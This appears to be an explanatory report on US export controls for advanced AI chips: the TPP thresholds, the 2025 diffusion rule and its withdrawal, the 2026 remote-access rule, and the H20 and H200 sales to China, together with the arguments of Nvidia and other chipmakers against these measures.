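# Chipmakers' opposition to AI export controls and chip location verification

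## What US chip export controls are and who is affected

US export controls on AI chips bar companies from sending the most powerful ones to China and certain other countries without a government licence. The controls date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since January 2025 Nvidia, which dominates the market for these chips, has fought proposals to extend the controls, and other chip firms and their trade associations have joined it on many of them. Some of the proposals would cover more countries or more chips. Others would require location verification, meaning that companies would have to confirm that a chip is still where they said it was going. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that three bills to tighten the controls had been included in the annual defence bill,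 though Congress had yet to vote on the final text.

### How a licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS keep a list of sensitive goods and require a licence before anyone exports them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them to a new owner within a foreign country. The exporter applies for the licence. For AI chips, that is usually the chipmaker or a company that builds servers around its chips. BIS decides together with other agencies, in practice the departments of Defense, State and Energy.

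The act also allows BIS to change its rules without notice or public comment, so companies often argue about a rule after it is in force. BIS's October 2023 rule took effect on 17 November, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) reached the bureau on 17 January.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a review policy for each kind of export. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer and weigh the application against stated criteria. Loveless writes in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* (2026), a law firm's note, that the presumption meant most applications were "automatically rejected". That is probably close to the practical result, though officials could still approve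 a sale. Much of the presumption's effect comes from companies deciding that applying is a waste of time. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from the presumption to case-by-case review. Officials expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because fewer companies would be discouraged from applying.

Under the same rule, an exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users (people who would run work on the chips over the internet) in China, Russia, Iran and five other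 places. A company headquartered in China faces the presumption of denial even for a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia.

### How BIS draws the line by performance

The controls define chips by performance, so a new product's specifications determine whether it is covered. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2022) that it issued the first version because China had announced its intent to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its military was using advanced computing to make faster and better decisions. The rule went on public display on 7 October 2022. By a public briefing six days later, Kendler (2022), the BIS official in charge of export administration, had received more than 100 written questions about it.

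That first rule applied only to chips with a processing-speed score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. It included link speed because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips working together, and slow links slow down the whole group. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept the processing speed but had slower links, and it could sell both in China without a licence.

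In October 2023 BIS closed that route with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the condition on links and kept the one on speed, under the name total processing performance, or TPP. The exact definition is

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers, and where a chip handles several sizes the highest score counts. Chipmakers normally advertise operations instead of steps, so for most purposes one multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800.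 That is more than three times the 4,800 line.

If the controls limited only the speed of each chip, makers could sell more, smaller chips instead. To counter this, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained at the time, BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The top tier of the controls covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and also those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A 500-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 4,000 therefore needs a licence, because its density is 8. According to Export Compliance Daily, a second, lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to some forty countries besides China, partly to stop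 Chinese buyers from getting the chips through third countries.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under this second set of limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, below the limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. It also reads data from its memory faster than the H100 does. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model as opposed to training one. In January 2026, BIS added a memory speed limit when it set the thresholds for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP threshold looks tailored to existing products, since the MI325X from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, has a TPP of about 20,900.

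| Chip | TPP (approx.) | First shipped | Sale to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Late 2022 | Licence needed; below the January 2026 line, so case by case |
| H20 | 2,370 | Early 2024 | Licence needed since April 2025; weaker than the H200, so presumably case by case |
| H200 | 15,800 | Mid-2024 | Licence needed, case by case; Nvidia has stopped selling it there |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Late 2024 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
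| Rubin (Vera Rubin) | 140,000 | August–October 2026 | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The TPP values are calculated from peak speeds that Nvidia advertises or that the trade press has reported. The Rubin figure is the least settled because it uses Nvidia's speed for training with 4-bit numbers, and the higher speed that Nvidia quotes for running models would give 200,000. (Vera is the general-purpose processor that Nvidia sells alongside the Rubin chip.) The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they use the same processor. The H200 has more and faster memory, another feature that buyers pay for but TPP doesn't measure. A single Rubin chip has at least eight times the TPP of an H200 on either Rubin figure, so the gap between what Chinese firms may apply to buy and what American firms can buy has widened since January 2026 without any change in the rule.

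### The companies and what they stand to lose

Nvidia and AMD design AI chips and have other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. Other firms supply the equipment that chip factories use. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make tools for other steps, such as laying down thin films, etching them and inspecting the result. A separate set of controls covers these tools, and the equipment makers depend more on China than Nvidia now does. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, according to Eastland.

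Chips often go from the chipmaker to a server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell, which puts them into finished machines and ships them. The large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) buy large numbers of chips, use some themselves and rent out the rest. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave specialize in renting out AI chips. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, either own chips or rent them. The big American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which is also a cloud company.

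These groups want different things from export policy. Chipmakers gain from every additional country they can sell to. Cloud companies want to be free to build data centres abroad, but they also compete for a limited supply of chips, so they might welcome a rule that put American buyers first. When a chip goes to a Chinese laboratory, a frontier developer's competitor gets a chip that the developer does not. Server makers face a particular legal risk because they often ship the goods and sign the paperwork.

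Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 103 per cent on a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) split the data-centre figure into $60.1 billion from the very large cloud operators and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, whose purchases had grown by 195 per cent in a year. Nvidia also has a direct financial interest in the success of neoclouds, companies that rent out computing power. It has signed conditional agreements with such companies worth at most $32 billion, as Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) noted.

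China's current share of Nvidia's revenue is less clear, because the latest full breakdown by country covers the fiscal year to January 2026. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for $19.7 billion of that year's $215.9 billion, or about 9 per cent, according to the copy of the accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Their share was 19 per cent the year before and 20 per cent the year before that. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its less advanced chips to China, according to Eastland. That is about 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue, though it may leave out other Chinese sales. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported that Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre processors in China.

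Nvidia has doubled its revenue in a year with almost none of it coming from China, so its stake there is mostly the sales it could make if the rules allowed them. Measures covering every foreign sale affect more of its existing business, because customers headquartered outside the United States made up 31 per cent of revenue in the year to January 2026. Almost two-thirds of that share came from Taiwan, where many server assemblers are based, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. Three direct buyers accounted for about 36 per cent of sales in the quarter to October 2026, and a direct buyer may be a server builder or integrator that supplies many other companies. Sales records alone therefore don't show where the chips ended up, and much of the argument over smuggling and location checks starts from that problem.

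Three trade associations do much of the industry's public arguing:

- The Semiconductor Industry Association represents American chip companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel among them, along with some foreign ones.
- SEMI represents the worldwide supply chain behind chip manufacturing, including the makers of equipment and materials.
- The Information Technology Industry Council has a broader membership of hardware, software and cloud companies, so both the sellers of AI chips and some of their biggest customers belong to it.

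### How a measure gets into the annual defence bill

Many of the fights took place during work on the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises military spending each year. It has passed every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach unrelated or loosely related bills to it. They can do so in committee, by an amendment on the House or Senate floor, or late in the year, when negotiators merge the two chambers' versions. At that last stage, an export control provision normally needs the consent of the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversee the subject. That is why the three bills of 2026 (the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment) depended on Tim Scott, the chairman of Senate Banking. Eastland described him as the last lawmaker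 whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December. The White House usually lobbies for its final changes during the same negotiations, so a measure can still be dropped at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers first claim on chips, removed from that year's package. Both chambers then vote on the merged text, and the president signs or vetoes it whole. BIS's founding statute on export controls, the act of 2018, also became law as part of a defence bill.

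People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe follow these disputes because training the most capable models takes many thousands of such chips, and only a few companies design or manufacture them. Chips are also physical objects, so they are easier to count, track or withhold than algorithms or data. If governments ever wanted to slow the most dangerous AI development, or check that another country was keeping an agreement to do so, they would need to know who holds the chips.

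## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

Until January 2025, the licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips applied to some forty countries, and to companies anywhere with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. On 13 January, a week before Joe Biden left office, his Commerce Department extended it to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule, capped the computing power that most countries could buy. It also put the first US export controls on AI models themselves. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so no exporter ever had to work within the caps. Chipmakers' and cloud companies' arguments against the caps have outlasted the rule, and Nvidia later compared the GAIN AI Act to the diffusion rule.

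### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries by the risk that chips sent there would reach unauthorised users. It largely exempted Taiwan and seventeen allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could keep buying without a licence once they certified that they would not transfer the chips to companies from elsewhere, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

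The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

All the other countries, about 120 according to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*, fell into a middle group that included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were exempt, including France but not Poland. The exemption depended on where a company was based as well as where the chips were going, so a Saudi company could not use it for a data centre in Germany. BIS wrote that the exempt governments had taken steps against diversion, and that companies there were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied security, but it did not publish an assessment of each country.

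### What the national cap allowed

For a middle country the central number was 790 million TPP. BIS would presume in favour of each licence application until the chips it had licensed for that country since the start of 2025 added up to this figure. After that it would refuse. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the country's allowance in H100s was

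$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000$$

Newer chips would have used it up faster. The same cap comes to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or about 5,600 Rubin chips.

BIS controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have reached that threshold in about two months. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the cluster's peak would be about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, a reasonable guess for a large training run, 10²⁶ operations would take about 59 days.

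Many buyers would have shared each country's chips, and BIS expected the largest training runs to keep growing. BIS also set an allowance for approved data-centre operators, aiming for clusters about twelve months behind what the most advanced models would need. For 2027 that allowance was 5.06 billion TPP per company in each country, more than six times the national cap. On BIS's forecast, a country's entire licensed stock would have been much too small by 2027 to train a model near the frontier.

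A buyer in a middle country had several ways to get chips:

| Route | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licence, where the government has given security assurances | up to double the national cap | 100,000 |
| Approved operator, one country | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
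| Approved operator from an exempt country, worldwide | 7 per cent of its computing power in any one middle country, 25 per cent in all of them | depends on the company |

For small orders, the seller had to get a certificate from the buyer and send it to BIS. BIS also let chips pass through foreign factories and warehouses on their way to customers without counting them towards the cap.

The last route mattered most to the American cloud companies. Once BIS had approved it, a company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in India and up to 250,000 in all the middle countries combined. It would also have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. A single large cloud company could therefore have installed more chips in a middle country than the country's own buyers could get under ordinary licences.

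The cap was probably more than most middle countries planned to buy by 2027, but it would have been tight for those that wanted to become centres of AI computing. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the United States had reached a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Each year's imports would be ten times the three-year cap, even if each chip counted as only one H100.

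### The conditions for approved operators

An operator that wanted approval had to accept many security terms. An accredited outside assessor had to certify its data centres every year against the US government's strictest standard for cloud services holding unclassified data. Server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed guards on patrol around the clock, or an alarm system with a response time of fifteen minutes. It had to screen staff for past work with the Chinese government or military, and remove any dependence on Chinese-made advanced chips. Twice a year it had to report to BIS how many chips it had and where they were. It also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the exempt countries.

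Operators seeking approval for a single country had to describe how they could verify that their chips had not left the country. BIS suggested "ping times to nearby secure servers" as one method, which measure how long a signal takes to travel to a server in a known place and back. Location checks later became a separate dispute, but in January 2025 they were one item on an application form, and Nvidia's statement on the rule did not mention them.

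### The control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train. It would presume denial for recipients based outside the exempt countries. Companies from exempt countries could store weights in a middle country if the site met the main security terms. The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad with controlled American chips.

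BIS exempted open models because it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. This threshold would have risen whenever someone published a better open model. Oddly, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a Swiss company but not to publish them.

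### The government's reasons

Much of the Bureau of Industry and Security's case for the rule concerned dangerous models that several parties, including China, might misuse. It cited a 2024 assessment by US intelligence agencies and a 2024 Homeland Security report for the claim that advanced models could help people without special training make chemical or biological weapons. It also expected such models to support powerful cyberattacks. One of its examples was a terrorist group that obtains a model's weights and so gains permanent access to the model's full abilities.

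BIS also wanted time, which is a reason to hold back exports even to friendly countries. It wrote that if chips and weights spread in stages, the government would better understand the risks of each generation of models, and safety measures could be ready before the most advanced weights and the largest clusters went abroad.

BIS's other reasons were more familiar. It pointed to press reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. It feared the chips would be used for military purposes and mass surveillance. It also cited the 2018 act, which directs it to protect American technological leadership.

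The fear of dangerous models supports some parts of the rule better than others. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model permanently, so this fear directly supports the licence for weights and the security terms. It supports the caps only if someone in a middle country would train a dangerous model or let an adversary use the chips. BIS did not limit what American companies trained at home or access to their models over the internet. Someone in Switzerland who wanted to build a bomb could still have asked an American chatbot for help, restricted only by the developer's own safeguards.

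BIS estimated only the rule's paperwork burden, which it put at 800 extra submissions. It did not estimate lost sales, and the 2018 act did not require it to.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia responded the same day with a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. He called the rule "misguided" and made several arguments against it, but gave no figures for lost sales or examples of harm.

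One of Finkle's objections was that the rule covered ordinary technology, including technology already in gaming PCs. He was right that some gaming cards are over the threshold of 4,800 TPP; Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about 5,300. But BIS had widened an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centres could go to any country outside the embargoed group without a licence. The rule would not have affected a gamer in Warsaw. The objection is stronger for data-centre chips, which ordinary companies use for ordinary purposes. The rule's defenders pointed to its exception for small orders, under which a university ordering a few hundred H100s would have needed only a signed certificate for the seller, not a licence. Whether the limit of 1,700 H100s a year is generous depends on the buyer.

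Finkle also complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and "without proper legislative review". The complaint about legislative review is weak, because Congress had authorised BIS in 2018 to write such rules without advance notice. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's note, described the rule as the product of "a broad interagency process", but that refers to consultation inside the government. BIS described a year's work with the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, and did not mention consulting the companies that would have to comply. It did allow 120 days for comments before compliance began. The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) shows 67 comments by mid-May, and the government had dropped the rule by then.

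The claim about lost leadership was that America wins through competition, and that the government would waste the advantage chip companies have earned if it decided how they sell abroad. Finkle wrote that the rule was "already undercutting U.S. interests", although it could not be enforced for another 120 days. The government never enforced the rule, so there is no direct evidence either way. The claim depends on whether buyers who could not get enough American chips would have found other chips, a point that Oracle and Microsoft argued in more detail.

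Finkle wrote more about the companies, start-ups and universities around the world that use AI in medicine, farming and manufacturing than about allies. Most of those organizations would have qualified for the small-order exception or could have rented computing power from an approved cloud company. Governments had more reason to complain, because BIS had put Poland, a NATO member, and Israel, one of Washington's closest partners, under the same default cap as countries with far weaker ties to the United States. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave security assurances, but the government still had to request the increase.

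He also wrote that the rule was an anti-China measure in name only and would do nothing for security. This was his boldest claim, and it has held up worst. Chinese companies were already buying chips through third countries when he wrote it, and in November 2026 the Trump administration imposed new licence requirements on six countries in the middle group.

### Oracle, Microsoft and the trade associations

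Oracle, which rents out computing power in many countries, criticised how the rule grouped countries. Finance News Network reported that its executive vice president Ken Glueck pointed out that Israel and Yemen were in the same tier. In the rule's defence, the tier set only a starting point. An Israeli operator with good security could have won approval and an allowance many times larger than a Yemeni one could hope for, and Israel's government could have negotiated a higher cap. But approval depended on a government review that nobody had yet been through, so a company planning a data centre could not be sure what it would be able to install.

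Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the commercial case against the rule in a February 2025 blog post. He objected to the numerical caps but was willing to keep the security standards. He warned that customers in places such as Poland, Switzerland and India would doubt that they could get enough American computing power in future and would look elsewhere. He compared this danger to China's earlier success in selling 5G telephone networks. Microsoft was among the companies best placed to win worldwide approval, so the 7 per cent limit would have affected it more than the national cap. His argument is stronger because it concerns customers' confidence in future supply, which a cap can damage long before anyone reaches it. BIS partly addressed this concern by publishing the allowances for three years ahead.

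John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the government was rushing out a major change days before the presidential transition and without meaningful input from industry. He warned that the rule would hand strategic markets to competitors. The Information Technology Industry Council had asked the Commerce Department a week earlier not to issue it. The rule affected SEMI's members less directly, because it covered finished chips and model weights, not chipmaking equipment.

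These critics all argued that a buyer who could not get an Nvidia chip would get a Huawei one. Seven Republican senators made the same point in April 2025, when they asked the commerce secretary to withdraw the rule. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, made the main counterargument in a January 2025 analysis of the rule. He argued that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, so it had few to offer anyone else.

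Evidence against the substitution argument came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee who ran BIS and had withdrawn the rule. He told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers. At that level of output, a capped country had very little to switch to. This answers the substitution argument for 2025 and probably for 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2027, the last year of the caps, or about a buyer choosing in 2025 whose software to build on for the next decade.

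Several prominent technology firms publicly criticised the rule, while other AI companies, including Anthropic, supported it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

### Withdrawal, and what replaced the rule

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson 2025) summarised the agency's reasons: the rule put unnecessary burdens on industry, caused friction with countries downgraded to a second tier, and "stifled American innovation". Nvidia and the cloud companies had made each of these points. BIS did not argue that the original worry about weapons and cyberattacks was mistaken.

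The timing suited the administration's trade policy. President Trump was visiting the Gulf, and hours later Nvidia and AMD announced large deals to supply Saudi Arabia, a middle-tier country, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Officials planned to negotiate access country by country, which would let them use chip supply as a bargaining tool. They had also considered cutting the small-order exception from about 1,700 H100s to 500, which would have been stricter than Biden's rule.

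BIS had promised not to enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) described the rule as formally rescinded. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) more accurately described the department as having initiated a rescission.

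BIS published three pieces of guidance on the same day:

- A list of warning signs and checks, to help exporters spot customers who might divert chips.
- A policy statement about the use of advanced chips to train AI models for Chinese or other embargoed parties, with military and weapons work the main concern.
- A notice about Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. BIS thought that their makers had probably broken US export controls, so that anyone anywhere who used, sold or financed them might be breaking the law as well.

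The industry had argued that caps would push buyers towards Chinese chips. In its Huawei notice, BIS threatened the buyers of such chips. It softened the wording of its press release within days.

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule through a new rule on remote access to chips, released in mid-November 2026 and effective 19 November. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the small-order exception and the scheme for approved data-centre operators. BIS instead required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, and to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved companies. It also required a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world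 that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, roughly the power of 760 H100s.

One law firm titled its note on the new rule *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and the comparison is partly fair. Both governments concluded that controls on China alone can be evaded through other countries. But the 2026 rule names a handful of places where BIS sees a high risk of diversion and sets no default cap for the other hundred or so. It also drops the control on model weights, the part of the 2025 rule that dealt most directly with terrorists and other non-state misusers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed to signs of a split inside the administration, because BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS is taking comments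 until 19 January 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026) and may still change the terms.

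## Selling weaker chips to China: the H20 and the H200

One warning about export controls is that buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips will turn to Huawei. Sales to China are a better test of this than the diffusion rule. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the US and Chinese governments both changed their policies on Nvidia's weaker chips, and the companies' sales figures show some of the results. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the United States gains by selling such chips to China. President Trump largely accepted this in December 2025, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

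### The two arguments

Huang has made his case in many speeches and investor calls. It goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese companies will get AI chips whatever Washington does. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei or another Chinese maker.
2. If they buy from Nvidia, their developers will keep using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Chinese AI models will work best on American hardware.
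3. The revenue pays for research on the next generation of American chips.
4. So selling chips to China, at least older or weaker ones, protects the American lead.

Programs written for CUDA do not run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which have their own software, so a company that switches has to rewrite and retest much of its code. If China's many AI developers did this, Huawei would gain a software base that it could also sell to customers abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim of the sales was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

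Opponents of the sales, such as Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, reason differently:

1. China can't make enough advanced chips, because export controls keep the best chipmaking tools and memory from its factories.
2. Its AI companies want more computing power than they can get, so they will buy American chips on top of Chinese ones, not in place of them.
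3. Each American chip therefore adds computing power that China would not otherwise have, for training better models and possibly for military work.
4. So each sale narrows the American lead.

The main disagreement is over how many Huawei sales an Nvidia sale displaces. Suppose a Chinese company buys 10,000 H200s, with a combined TPP of 158 million. If it would otherwise have bought Ascend chips with the same combined TPP, Huawei loses the sale and China's total computing power stays the same. If Huawei had no chips to spare, it loses no sales, and China's total rises by the full 158 million. So Nvidia can take business from Huawei only to the extent that its chips do not add to China's computing power.

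A Chinese company that is short of chips might run both Nvidia's and domestic ones and still write its most important code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A supporter of sales could therefore accept that China is short of chips and argue that keeping it dependent on CUDA is worth giving it more computing power. This argument will appeal more to someone who expects a contest between platforms lasting decades than to someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive, who will care most about computing power now.

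### The H20: a ban, then a 15 per cent share

In April 2025 US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments that it could no longer use. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia reused some of the materials.

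The ban lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Many lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia said at the end of August that the government had still not put the arrangement into a regulation.

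By then Chinese officials were telling companies to avoid the H20. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended some of the officials. In September they told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

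Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) noted that Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. The government's 15 per cent share would have been $7.5 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and a more competitive Chinese market, according to a call transcript on the blog Climateer Investing (2025).

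### The H200: a 25 per cent share, and a stockpile in Hong Kong

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 per cent share. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 and is much closer to what American companies were using. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted by Asianet Newsable, found that month that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters relied mainly on Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200.

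Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described Washington's apparent reasoning that selling the H200 but holding back the newer Blackwell chips could slow China's push for its own chips without giving up the US lead. Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never allowed it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

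The government collects its 25 per cent as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them to the United States for testing, where the government charges the duty before they go to China. This route probably avoids the constitutional problem with the H20 deal, since Congress and the president have wide powers to tax imports. BIS's January 2026 rule set the other terms. Kessler, the head of BIS, made an argument close to Huang's, saying that selling the H200 under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

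Reuters reported at the end of December that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. The companies wanted the chips mainly for training, because the Chinese alternatives were better suited to running finished models, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). Nvidia hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February. But Beijing had not approved any purchases, and officials were considering requiring buyers to purchase a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

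Beijing decided to approve each purchase separately through its state planning agency. By May 2026, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each, but in mid-July a US official told Congress that Nvidia had shipped only a very small quantity. The first large deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

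CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by November. Their combined TPP is about 9.5 billion, twelve times what the diffusion rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country buy over three years. At 700 watts each, the chips would need 420 megawatts, excluding cooling.

On 17 November 2026 Kress, interim chief executive during Huang's brief absence, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to October, although its August forecast for that quarter had assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China. Financial Express pointed out that that figure covers all licensed Hopper chips, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200.

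Kress gave no reason for stopping, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* noted that she did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had refused most of the H200s before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Pressure in Washington may also have contributed, as BIS had released its remote-access rule the day before and Congress was working on a bill to bar sales of Blackwell-class chips.

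### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang has said that the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market from 95 per cent to practically zero. The research firm IDC puts it at 34 per cent for the first half of 2026, still the largest of any company. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, gave IDC's figures for the main suppliers of data-centre AI chips:

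| Supplier | Share of shipments, January–June 2026 | Chips (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | 380,000 |
| Total | 100% | 2,008,000 |

The first two chip counts and the total are IDC's, and the rest follow from the rounded shares.

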